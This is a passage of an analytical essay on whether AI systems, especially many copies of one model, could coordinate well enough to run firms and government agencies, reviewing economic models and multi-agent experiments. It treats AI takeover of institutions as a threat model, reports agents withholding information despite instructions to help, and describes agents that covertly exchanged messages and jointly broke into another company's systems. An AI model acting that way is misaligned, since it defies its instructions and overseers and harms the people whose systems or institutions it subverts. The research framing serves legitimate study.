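Even honest and complete records have to be simplified before anyone can act on them. Farrell and Shalizi describe AI as a "social technology", like markets and bureaucracies, because all of these make a complicated society manageable by simplifying it. Every simplification, such as a price or a census category, leaves out information, and people can exploit the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just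 enough good wheat into poorer wheat to sell the whole lot at the higher grade, at the farmers' expense.

Farrell and Shalizi were responding partly to Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), who argue that AI as capable as people could transform government agencies, but worry that it might make the state too powerful or leave it too weak. Farrell and Shalizi quote a passage in which Bullock and colleagues imagine a single vast system that carries out all of a bureaucracy's tasks. Farrell and Shalizi reply that AI models do well on average by doing worse in unusual cases, and may give no sign when a case is unusual. A clerk who meets a strange application can stop and rethink what the rule is for, whereas an algorithm may just apply it. Similarly, software that summarizes public comments is good at grouping common complaints but poor at noticing the one letter that describes a new problem.

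Some of the research behind this reply dates from 2019 and 2024, and AI has become much better at unfamiliar problems since then. AI should also be judged against human hierarchies, where a report can lose information at every layer. An AI that read the original files and summarised them once would avoid most of those losses, and it could reread the files when something looked odd.

Farrell and Shalizi accept much of this. They think language models could solve much of Hayek's problem inside large organisations, for example by linking paperwork from a field office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida. AI could also translate between the American armed services, whose separate vocabularies cause so much confusion that the Defense Department runs a programme to standardise terms. It could turn a leader's general policy into specific instructions, for example by working out what China's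 economic strategy means for a maker of ball bearings. That would reduce control loss, although officials might get different instructions by wording their questions differently.

Their other objection is that officials constantly have to choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. American war planners in the 1940s had to divide materials between the armed forces and civilians, and no amount of data could have determined the right balance. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that AI will make government neutral, but it would matter less to an AI that already had settled priorities.

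### Better information, same incentives

A well-informed organisation may still make bad decisions if the people in it have no reason to make good ones. Two writers debated this in the magazine Pax Machina in 2026. Nick Caputo, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, describes bureaucracy as the way a society perceives, reasons, decides and remembers on a large scale. He expects AI to improve all four and to make agencies' reasoning easier for outsiders to examine.

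The economist James Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies that Caputo describes what agencies could do but ignores what their staff gain by doing it. His main example is the American system for writing regulations. An agency must publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignores a significant comment. The system sometimes works well. When a government auditor surveyed 52 agency offices, nearly all said comments had led to some substantive change in their final rules.

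A detailed comment to a government agency used to take a lot of work to write, so it was a sign that the sender had something at stake and knew the subject. AI lets anyone produce one with almost no effort. Even before that, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal internet regulations were fabricated, according to New York's attorney general. Broughel compares the result to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a low price for all of them, and owners of good cars stop selling. If agencies start to discount every comment, people who know the subject will stop writing them.

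Agencies could respond by using AI to check the claims in a comment instead of judging it by how well it is written. That would work for a claim about published data, but much less well for a factory's private estimate of its own costs. The fake comments of 2017 show how easily someone can flood the comment system, but not that informed people stopped using it.

Broughel's other point, which is harder to answer, is that the reasons an agency publishes may differ from the reasons it acted on, and officials who have already made up their minds could use AI to write a more convincing justification. Caputo answers that Congress, the courts and the public could use their own AI to examine the decisions directly, though he agrees that the law would probably have to change as well. This would work only if those overseers wanted to look and had some power over the agency when they found something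 wrong.

An AI trying to run an agency through its existing staff would also need such power. It might see at once that a justification was hollow, but the official who wrote it would still have the same reasons to resist. Like the officials behind the Oakland hangar, the AI would know about the problem but could not force a change. Replacing the staff with AI systems might remove the resistance, if the replacements could work together better than people do.

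## Why might copies of one AI coordinate better than people?

The staff of an organisation want different things, know different things and can't see what their colleagues are thinking. Copies of one AI model would start with the same knowledge and habits, and perhaps the same goals. If these similarities let thousands of copies coordinate closely, an AI could replace a human organisation with one that had little internal friction.

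### From merging AIs to automated firms

In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai compared two ways for companies to cooperate. Trading means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing some good deals because neither company knows what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but worsens the agency problem for as long as the merged company exists. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then giving it everything they own. They would have to check its goals only once, while building it, so Dai thought merging would suit AIs much better than it suits companies.

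Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), and soon afterwards realised that AIs might not need to merge. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) describes a company whose workers are all AIs that try to do what the chief executive wants. Larger firms have advantages in many industries. They can spread the cost of a factory over more sales, and an engine maker and a car maker that merge no longer each add their own profit margin. Human firms stop growing anyway because, in Dai's account, coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. A company of loyal AIs would avoid nearly all the costs that come from differences in values, such as office politics, auditing and employees who hide what they know. Considering efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy, and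 thought some countries might try it.

Copies of one AI should have fewer conflicts of interest than people do. The two fishing crews overfish their lake because each cares only about its own earnings. If copies of one AI ran both boats for the same owner, neither would gain by taking the other's fish. Mutual doubt should also be easier to overcome. In the effort game, a copy could expect the other players to reason as it does and make the same choice, provided they all had the same information. A participant in the forum discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) suggested that AIs might coordinate very well if they were all nearly the same AI.

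Dai's argument applies less to information frictions. A loyal copy in one warehouse still knows things that a copy in another doesn't, and it has to work out which of those things the other needs to know.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo was less sure that the copies would share goals. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), he treats a large group of cooperating AIs as a single artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning an AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. He compares the group to humanity, since no single clever human could have overpowered the chimpanzees, but millions of people who built up and shared knowledge did. A group of AIs could redesign its own rules for sharing information, which should be much easier than redesigning a brain. But if each member learns from its own rewards, the members may end up with different goals and cooperate only when it suits them. Training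 them as a team is also difficult, because an AI learning a new skill may get in the others' way at first and then learn from the team's lower score to stop trying.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a more detailed picture in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. The copies review every software change and handle every negotiation, while a central AI absorbs what they learn. The firm could also copy a team that had worked well and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel expects no agency problem inside such a firm and "approximately no miscommunication", though he is only 25 per cent sure that the essay is roughly right.

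Patel expects some frictions to survive. Even a perfectly unified firm needs an outside test of its plans, such as profit and loss, and a firm that grows too large may drift away from what its customers want. The AIs running the company would know everything about it, while shareholders would know no more than they do today. This would worsen the agency problem between the firm and its owners, which would help an AI that wanted to escape their control.

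### Sending thoughts instead of words

Patel's hope of near-perfect communication depends on AIs exchanging their internal states. Before a language model produces a word, it computes long lists of numbers that hold more detail than the word itself. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes a way for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, to send these lists directly to each other. The receiving agent takes the lists as input in place of text, but it needs an adapter, a small extra component trained to rescale and interpret the numbers. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of such methods, covers others that give models of different designs a shared internal language without altering the models.

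This could remove much of what is lost when one person summarises a problem for another. The copies would still have to choose what to send, because a copy that receives a thousand others' complete thoughts has to find the part that matters. Patel himself suggests that AIs may do better to keep using something like words, because having to compress a thought makes the sender work out what is important.

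### Competence and coordination

Unlike the writers above, Imas and colleagues work out how well AIs would have to coordinate before the limits on an organisation's size disappeared. Their mathematical model of firms separates two abilities. Competence is skill at the work itself, such as coding or writing, and it raises output per member by the same proportion whatever the firm's size. Coordination is the ability to work well with others, and it determines how output per member changes as the firm grows.

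In their worked example, a firm with *m* members, competence *L* and average coordination *y* has an output per member of

*L* × exp(*φm*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)ʸ × 1/(1 + *m*)

where *φ* is 7/4. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly in small firms and then levels off, since there are only so many ways to split a job. The next term is what members gain by building on their colleagues' work, and the last is what they lose by spreading their attention over more colleagues.

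If *y* is below 1, the loss of attention eventually wins. Output per member then peaks at a best size of

*φ*/(1 − *y*) − 1

In the example, most people have a *y* of 0.75, so the best firm size is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or six members. A few are excellent coordinators with a *y* of 0.97. A firm that averaged 0.97 would do best with 1.75/0.03 − 1, or about 57 members. As *y* approaches 1, the best size grows without limit. The table shows output per member for a firm with a competence of 1.

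| Members | *y* = 0.75 | *y* = 0.97 | *y* = 1 | *y* = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 57 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 11.5 |

Doubling competence would double every figure in the table without changing the best sizes, whereas improving coordination does change them. The coordination threshold, which is 1 in this example, is the level above which output per member keeps rising as an organisation grows. At exactly 1, output per member rises towards a ceiling of about 5.8. Above 1, it has no ceiling, and the limit that Coase described disappears.

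The best size is the most efficient one, but the table shows that a firm may lose little efficiency by exceeding it. When *y* is 0.97, a firm of 1,000 gets about 6 per cent less from each member than a firm of 57, but its total output is more than 16 times as large. Firms that compete on price can't ignore a 6 per cent difference, but an AI that wanted influence could probably accept much more waste than that. It might therefore build a very large organisation without reaching the threshold.

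### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues use the two abilities to distinguish four levels of AI. They place each in an imaginary economy with six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who can sell to a very large market or a niche one.

| Kind of AI | Task skills | Coordination | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but no better than the best people | At least the human average, but below 1 | AI firms have about seven copies. Everyone keeps a job, at lower pay |
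| Supercompetent AI | Better than every person | No higher than 1 | AI firms still have about seven copies. Human coordinators work with AI |
| Supercooperative AI | No better than the best people | Above 1 | One giant AI firm serves the large market. Human firms survive in the niche market |
| Artificial superintelligence | Better than every person | Above 1 and better than every person | One giant AI firm serves the large market. Human specialists keep work in the niche market |

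An AI can therefore be far better than people at every task and still work best in teams of seven. AIs with modest skills can take over a large market if they cooperate well enough. Above the threshold, a bigger firm always costs less to run per unit of output. If *y* is 1.1, for example, a large firm can double its output with about 88 per cent more copies.

The change can also come suddenly. In one version of the example, AI coordination rises slowly from 0.80. Near 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human ones and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. Testing one AI at a time would not reveal this in advance, so Imas and colleagues want researchers to measure how output grows with the number of identical copies.

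These scenarios follow from the model's assumptions, and Imas and colleagues stress that they are not forecasts. They admit the formula is a little "ad hoc". In practice, they expect regulation, rival AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to stop one firm from absorbing a whole market.

The AI's coordination ability is also an input to the model, so the model can't show whether copies would ever pass the threshold. Imas and colleagues call this an open empirical question, and judge from tests so far that today's AI teams fall short of the threshold.

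### When copies learn different things

World-model divergence, which appears in Wentworth's story about Pinky, is a reason to think that copies would permanently fall short. As agents learn different things, the concepts they use to describe the world drift apart, even if the agents are copies of one model.

Suppose one copy manages a hospital's supplies for a year while another runs a shipping line. The hospital copy starts using "urgent" for anything a patient needs within the hour, while the shipping copy uses it for anything due this week. A short glossary would fix that. But the shipping copy may also have learnt to recognise a type of unreliable customer from a pattern in their orders that nobody has named. Before the hospital copy could watch for suppliers of the same type, the shipping copy would have to pass on much of what it has learnt about shipping.

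The copies would stay identical if none learnt anything, but then none could specialise. They could instead pool all their new knowledge at regular intervals. If each of 1,000 copies recorded a gigabyte of experience a day and sent it to all the others, they would transfer about a million gigabytes a day. With ten times as many copies, they would transfer a hundred times as much. Patel's central AI, which collects what the copies learn and could send back a single update, would need far fewer transfers. But it would have to decide which lessons to keep, much as a head office has to decide which reports to read.

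Once copies differ, the selection pressure that spoilt Pinky's human managers could spoil the copies too. Patel suggests that an automated firm might give its more successful departments extra money and computing power, which would create this pressure.

How much the copies drift apart depends on how they learn. AI companies usually run many copies with the same fixed weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and give each copy its own instructions and documents. One copy can then catch up with another by reading its notes. Patel expects even specialised AIs to share most of their factual knowledge, because facts take up little space. He points out that Llama-7B, a small model, already stores more knowledge about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has.

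Concepts may also be easier to share than the story assumes. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be certain that its concept translates into another agent's terms, when the two make the same predictions about something but may explain it in different ways. For example, in a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature, either of two separate pockets of gas is enough to reveal the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the details of one pocket give no further clue to the details of the other, so temperature accounts for everything the two have in common. Any other agent that can fully explain what the pockets have in common must therefore have a concept from which the temperature follows.

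Wentworth and Lorell prove that a concept that meets both conditions always translates in this way, and that no other concept is guaranteed to. If the conditions hold only approximately, the translation is approximate too. They also point out that shared concepts are common. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they already divided up the world much as adults do. Engineers have merged separately trained AI models, which suggests that the models represent things in similar ways.

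The proof only partly addresses world-model divergence, because it assumes the agents already make the same predictions, and copies with different experience may not. It also shows that a translation exists without showing how much work it would take to find. Many concepts fail the proof's conditions. Temperature can be measured in any part of the gas, but a leak in a warehouse roof can be seen in only one corner. The proof is therefore less reassuring about the local knowledge that Hayek had in mind than about broad concepts.

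Differences between copies' world models will probably slow the copies down without stopping them. A surgeon and an electrician have much less in common than two copies of one model, and they can still work on the same hospital. Wentworth thought this divergence would be a major barrier only if the shared background that copies need grew very fast as tasks got harder, and if breaking hard tasks into simple ones took a great deal of work. He found the second condition realistic for complex tasks, but he did not expect divergence to be much of an obstacle overall.

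### The same blind spots

Copies that stay alike also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five inspectors misses one fault in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only one fault in 100,000. If they are copies that overlook the same faults, all five will miss one in ten, and the last four inspections will find nothing that the first one missed.

Imas and colleagues cite a 2004 finding by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a varied group of problem solvers can beat a group of the individually best ones, because the best tend to share blind spots. The imaginary economy has a similar feature. Each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, which a single weak skill pulls down sharply. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A firm with equal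 numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would beat each of these people individually, but a firm of its copies would still have a competence of only 4.

An organisation could get some variety by using models from several developers or by training its copies on different material. But it would then lose some of the common knowledge, and perhaps the common goals, that made copies attractive.

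Shared mistakes would be most dangerous for an AI that ran many institutions at once. When people run a country's banks, some of them usually avoid the worst loans, but copies of one AI might all make the same bad loans in the same month. Anyone who wanted to resist the AI could also reuse a trick that had fooled one copy on the others. *The Artificial Self* (2026), an essay on how AIs understand their own identity, notes that a user can often rewind a conversation with an AI and try a different approach, remembering what failed when the AI does not.

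### Trusting another AI

The company Dai described in 2019 works only if its AIs are loyal to the chief executive, and developers have no reliable way to confirm that. An AI with its own aims would have similar trouble verifying other AIs' aims. Reading another AI's program wouldn't be enough, because that AI might show it one program and run a different one.

Dai saw this problem in 2008, so Dai proposed that two AIs build a new one together and inspect it as they went. AIs that could not merge might each agree to rewrite their own goals, but they might need a trusted third party to check that all of them had done so. Dai asked who could do the checking once only two groups were left.

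Copies of one model have better grounds than people for trusting each other, since each can consider what it would do in the other's place. But two copies with the same goal can still be rivals, for example if each wants to keep itself running and there is only enough computing power for one.

Whether copies would think this way depends on what each of them counts as itself. According to *The Artificial Self*, that could be a single conversation, the model's weights, the character the model plays or all the running copies together. In the essay's experiments, telling an AI to identify with one of these rather than another could change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. A copy that identified with the whole group might sacrifice itself for the others, while one that identified with its own conversation might not.

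A copy also needs to know whom it is dealing with. AIs have little independent evidence about their surroundings, so an opponent could forge a message from another copy or place the AI in a simulated office. And if the other party breaks a deal, an AI today has no obvious way to hold that party to account.

*The Artificial Self* notes that AIs could oversee each other with every tool that people develop for overseeing AI. A central AI might check its subordinates' internal states for signs of disloyalty and retrain any that showed them, which no human boss can do with employees. If one copy found a good way to divide up a job, the rest could adopt it immediately. A commenter on the paper thought that AIs would coordinate unusually well mainly in teams designed to cooperate, such as groups of AI agents that write software together.

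One contributor to *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* argued that sufficiently intelligent AIs will see that coordination gets them more of what they want, and will be clever enough to overcome any obstacles to it. This is plausible when all the AIs gain from cooperating and the obstacle is technical, such as checking a program. It is less convincing when one of them would gain by cheating, because its intelligence would also help it cheat.

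### Firms that still employ people

In the work discussed so far, the copies deal mainly with each other. The firms that Dai and Patel describe have no human workers. Imas and colleagues include people, but only as employees who take the best-paid work on offer. Nobody in their economy turns down a job because they object to the firm's plans, and nobody outside a firm can veto what it does.

Even willing employees could remove much of an AI's advantage, because the best size in the worked example depends on the average coordination of all members. Suppose the AI copies have a *y* of 1.02 and the people have 0.75. If people make up more than about 7 per cent of the firm, the average falls below 1 and the firm has a best size again. If they make up a quarter, the average is 0.9525 and the best size is only about 36 members.

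That calculation is probably too harsh, since a firm could arrange its work so that most copies never dealt with a person. An AI working through an existing agency or company would have less freedom to do this, at least until it had replaced most of the staff.

Better coordination among copies does even less about outsiders who refuse to cooperate, as World Airways did over hiring in Oakland.

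## How well do AI agents coordinate in tests and in use?

The main reason to hope that copies of one AI will work together smoothly is that they have so much in common. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether that is enough by comparing multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents exchange messages while working on one task, with one agent working alone. Teams have done badly in most of these experiments. Over the same period, OpenAI has run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, and AI has made rapid progress in mathematics. Either the experiments are misleading, or mathematics happens to suit large teams, or teamwork has contributed little to the progress.

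### Splitting the data among agents

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the data for each problem equally among a team of agents. In one task, each agent receives part of a long list of numbers, and the team has to find the largest number in the whole list. The agents decide what to tell each other and when. After a limited number of rounds, each agent submits an answer, and the team's score is the share of its agents that answer correctly.

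The 30 tasks fall into three levels of difficulty. Finding the largest number is in the easiest level because one agent can collect a single figure from each of the others. In the middle level, each agent mostly needs data from its two neighbours, such as when a team computes a running total along a line. In the hardest level, any agent may need data from any other. For example, sorting a list requires every agent to end up with the whole list in the right order.

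The teams consisted of 2 to 100 copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, and their average success rates were 37, 17 and 8 per cent respectively. To find out how much of the failure came from coordination, Liu and colleagues also gave a single agent all the data. Pairs of GPT-OSS-120B agents succeeded 15 to 49 per cent less often than the single agent. Teams of 50 succeeded 80 to 100 per cent less often on the two harder levels. These levels were not much harder for the single agent, whose success rate was only about 15 percentage points lower on the hardest level than on the easiest.

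The agents did exchange information. On the easiest level, DeepSeek-V3.1 earned 88 per cent of the available partial credit but had a success rate of only 62 per cent, which suggests that its agents gathered nearly everything they needed but failed to put it together. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiments, by contrast, often never mentioned the decisive facts.

The test is harder than ordinary work in some ways. All 50 agents had to produce the correct sorted list, whereas a company would need only one copy. Liu and colleagues also left the agents to organise themselves, but a firm could appoint one agent to collect the data.

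### How two copies misunderstand each other

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of AI agents on 32 puzzles that a single agent can usually solve. They gave each of two copies of one model half of the information and let them talk for up to 50 exchanges. The "collaboration tax" is how far the pair's average score falls below the score of one agent that sees everything.

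The eleven models tested were GPT-5 and four smaller OpenAI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. The weakest models succeeded about half as often in pairs as they did alone. This gap shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the best models did worse in pairs than alone.

All eleven lost most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path through a grid. These require the agents to agree on a frame of reference. If one agent counts rows from the top and the other counts from the bottom, "row 2" means a different place to each of them. World-model divergence would make such misunderstandings worse, but identical copies that have learned the same things can still have them, because the same map can be described in several equally good ways.

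Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four stages of the conversation. Suppose two agents are planning a delivery route, and each has half of the road map.

1. **Grounding.** The agents should state only facts that appear on one of the two maps. This stage fails if one of them invents a bridge.
2. **Querying.** Each should ask about what it can't see, such as whether a road on the other half is closed.
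3. **Integration.** They should write out the combined map before choosing a route.
4. **Re-derivation.** The agent that receives a proposed route should retrace it before agreeing.

If an agent invented a fact, the pair never recovered later in the conversation. Failure to integrate was the best single predictor of how much a pair lost. Most failed conversations went wrong at two or more stages.

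The researchers then added a short instruction about each stage, which recovered a substantial part of the loss. A few sentences can't supply a missing ability, so part of the problem is probably the models' poor conversational habits. These should be easier to fix in AI than in people, because the owner of a thousand copies can edit the instructions they all receive, whereas training a firm's staff to listen better may take years.

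### Withholding help that costs nothing

Misunderstanding doesn't explain every failure. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten agents running the same model start with different pieces of information, 100 in all. Each agent always has two tasks to complete, and each task needs four pieces. A public list shows which agent has each piece. An agent can request or send any number of pieces, and it keeps a copy of whatever it sends. All ten are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue, but the revenue from a task goes to the agent that completes it, so an agent earns nothing for itself by helping.

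The best strategy is to ask for every missing piece, send every piece that someone requests, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Each task takes two rounds, one to request the missing pieces and one to submit. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore complete 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in a 20-round game. A simple program that followed this strategy averaged 204 tasks, because information spreads as the game goes on.

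Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unhelpfulness from lack of skill. In one version, the system made every request, and the agents had to decide whether to answer. In another, the system answered every request, and the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows the number of tasks completed as a percentage of the number the simple program completed.

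| Model | Ordinary game | System makes the requests | System answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 played almost perfectly when help arrived automatically, but its copies completed only 15 per cent of the possible tasks when they had to choose to send information. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information. They also found explicit decisions to hold back in the private notes that the poorly performing models wrote before acting.

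The figures for o3-mini fit this explanation less well. In the ordinary game its copies answered 95 per cent of requests, but they did far worse when the system made every request for them. They may have been unable to handle so many messages.

A small bonus for each honest reply improved the performance of models that withheld information. Models that lacked skill gained more from step-by-step instructions, which roughly doubled their output. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that copies have no agency problem, because all ten agents were the same model with the same instructions, and in several cases they behaved as if they were competing.

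### When extra agents help

Whether a team beats a single agent depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total computing budget.

Centrally directed teams of AI agents did up to 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis. Teams of equals did about 9 per cent better on web search, where it helps to look in several places at once. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent, on planning in a game where each move restricts the next.

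Central direction also limited the growth of errors. By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors grew about 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately and about 4-fold in teams where a central agent checked the work. In Veetil's simulation, the coordinator spread mistakes, but it accepted whatever number each member reported.

Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could succeed more than about 45 per cent of the time. With a fixed budget, each agent in a team has less computing power to think with, and uses some of it to read and write messages. The team gains little in return when one agent would probably have succeeded alone. This finding matters less for an organisation that can afford to give every agent a full budget. The statistical model behind it is also rough. It picked the best team structure for 87 per cent of the combinations held back to test it, but explained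 only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a similar result. With some important exceptions, a single agent did at least as well as a team with the same computing power, which the Stanford researchers attribute to information lost at every handoff between agents.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to eight agents, built from Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, on exam questions. With the larger models, performance often rose and then fell as the team grew. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5 answered 61 per cent of questions correctly with two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight. The researchers padded the conversations to equal length, so the decline did not come from having more text to read.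 But each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the four-agent team got only four to six more answers right, out of 51, than the two- and eight-agent teams.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a 2026 study of agents that build web software, lists explanations that earlier researchers have offered for such limits: agents repeat each other's work, they are too similar to contribute much that is new, and coordinating them takes more work as their number grows.

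*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) shows mathematically how a small change can make a useful team of agents useless. In the paper's model, the agents at the bottom of a hierarchy each vote yes or no. Each agent above them takes the majority of the votes it receives and passes the result up.

Suppose each agent at the bottom of a hierarchy is right 55 per cent of the time, each superior hears from three subordinates, and their mistakes are independent. If one message in ten arrives reversed, the first superior is right about 56 per cent of the time, and adding more layers eventually raises this to about 94 per cent. If one message in five arrives reversed, the first superior is right only 54.5 per cent of the time, and each further layer brings accuracy closer to 50 per cent. The threshold between these two outcomes is one reversed message in six.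 Agents that share some of their mistakes, as copies do, can tolerate fewer reversed messages.

In Williamson's model of control loss, extra layers always make messages worse, because nobody compares one message with another. In the model discussed here, they can make the final answer better or worse, depending on which side of the threshold the team falls. Simulations confirmed the threshold under the model's assumptions, but they don't establish which side real teams are on.

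### More agents or longer thought

An organisation with spare computing power can run more agents or let one agent think for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two in a short September 2026 post on "swarms", large teams of agents that work in parallel (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). To perform as well as a single agent, a swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory the swarm could finish in about half the time.

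Running ten times as many agents helped only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that rate continued, 100 agents would match one agent given 9 to 25 times as many tokens, and 1,000 would match one given 27 to 125 times as many. Economists have found similar diminishing returns when people work in large groups, and call the effect "stepping on toes".

By this measure, swarms fall well short of the coordination threshold, because each extra agent adds less than the one before. But their total output keeps rising as they grow, and they save time. Ord had hoped the returns from adding agents would be lower. According to Clark, they are high enough that swarms could make a runaway acceleration of AI research more likely.

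The comparison may also favour the single agent. Ord acknowledges that the data stop before a single agent's reasoning exceeds its context window, which is a million tokens for some current models. Beyond that length, the agent has to work from a summary of its earlier reasoning. It would then lose information much as a team does when its members send each other summaries, and a swarm might become competitive.

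### Would newer models do better?

None of the controlled tests used the strongest models of autumn 2026. By then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released successors to all of their models named here, and newer downloadable models had overtaken the three that Liu, Yang and colleagues used. The tests provide conflicting evidence about how much this matters. In the paired puzzles, more capable models lost less. In the free-help game, Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its score, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule one out.

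The two results may be compatible. The paired puzzles mostly test conversational skill, which could well improve along with a model's other skills. The game also tests whether agents follow an instruction to help when they have nothing to gain, which greater intelligence doesn't guarantee.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected people to spend a long time working out how to organise agents, as they do when building a company. He now thinks he was wrong and that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do" (Mollick, 2026, *The Dot and the Swarm*). This is an experienced user's impression, but it concerns much newer models than those in the experiments.

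OpenAI researcher Noam Brown discussed in Patel's 2026 interview *Noam Brown* how hard it is to teach AI agents teamwork. Imas and colleagues report that agents trained as a team easily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the job. Ngo foresaw a similar difficulty in 2020. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* nevertheless predicts that agents will interact and coordinate more than today's systems require.

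Imas and colleagues report that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to work separately in a security test found a way to exchange messages and broke into another company's systems together. Weak teamwork on assigned tasks therefore doesn't prove that agents can't coordinate.

### Thousands of agents at once

Imas and colleagues mention OpenAI's large teams of agents, which worked on mathematics during what Patel calls an explosion of progress in the subject. Agents in such a team need little skill at coordination if each can do a separate part of the work.

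Some scientific work divides easily. Agents searching a DNA database for new enzymes could each examine a separate part without knowing what the others were doing, and would need to report only promising results. This resembles the easiest level of the test by Liu, Yang and colleagues, where DeepSeek-V3.1 still succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time in teams of 100.

A proof is harder to divide, because later steps rely on earlier ones. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai 2026) simulates agents on tasks of this kind, where a step can start only after the steps it depends on are complete. Suppose a job has 100 one-hour steps, and the longest chain of dependent steps has 40. No team can finish in less than 40 hours, so even a thousand agents would be at most two and a half times as fast as one.

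Mathematics has two features that make up for this. First, agents can try many routes to a proof at once, and only one has to work, although copies of one model may get stuck in the same places. Second, a computer can check a finished step, so other agents can build on it without trusting the agent that wrote it. This largely solves the problem of re-derivation, the last of the four stages at which conversations fail.

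Imas and colleagues report that Brown attributes less than 10 per cent of recent AI breakthroughs to coordination among agents, and the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for much longer than before. This is one researcher's judgement, but Brown works at the company that ran those large teams of agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) also doubts that swarms will dramatically increase what AI can do.

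How much this limits AI depends on how much useful work can be split into parts that need little shared context. Epoch AI calls the exact share an open problem but believes most economically relevant tasks can be split this way, especially if agents can occasionally share what they know.

Institutions do some work that splits into separate tasks and some whose parts depend on each other. An agency could give each of a thousand agents its own pile of benefit claims and have a central agent check a sample of the decisions. Drafting a national budget would require much closer coordination, because money spent on hospitals can't be spent on schools. On work like that, today's agents would probably do better with one of them in charge than as equals, and a single agent might do better still if it could consider the whole problem at once.

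## What has happened when AI works inside human organisations?

A team made up only of AI agents can work without human colleagues, but with most AI at work today, one person decides what it should do and another approves the result. Enough companies now use AI this way that researchers can measure how much its speed helps them finish work sooner.

### Two forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected institutions to slow AI down a great deal. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, and predicted that its large economic and social effects would take decades. In their account, after a better AI model is invented, companies have to build products around it, and a hospital or a bank then has to buy one, train its staff and change its procedures. Each stage limits how fast AI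 can spread, so a sudden improvement in the models would not change society equally suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor offered this as a worldview and a median forecast, and did not try to answer every objection.

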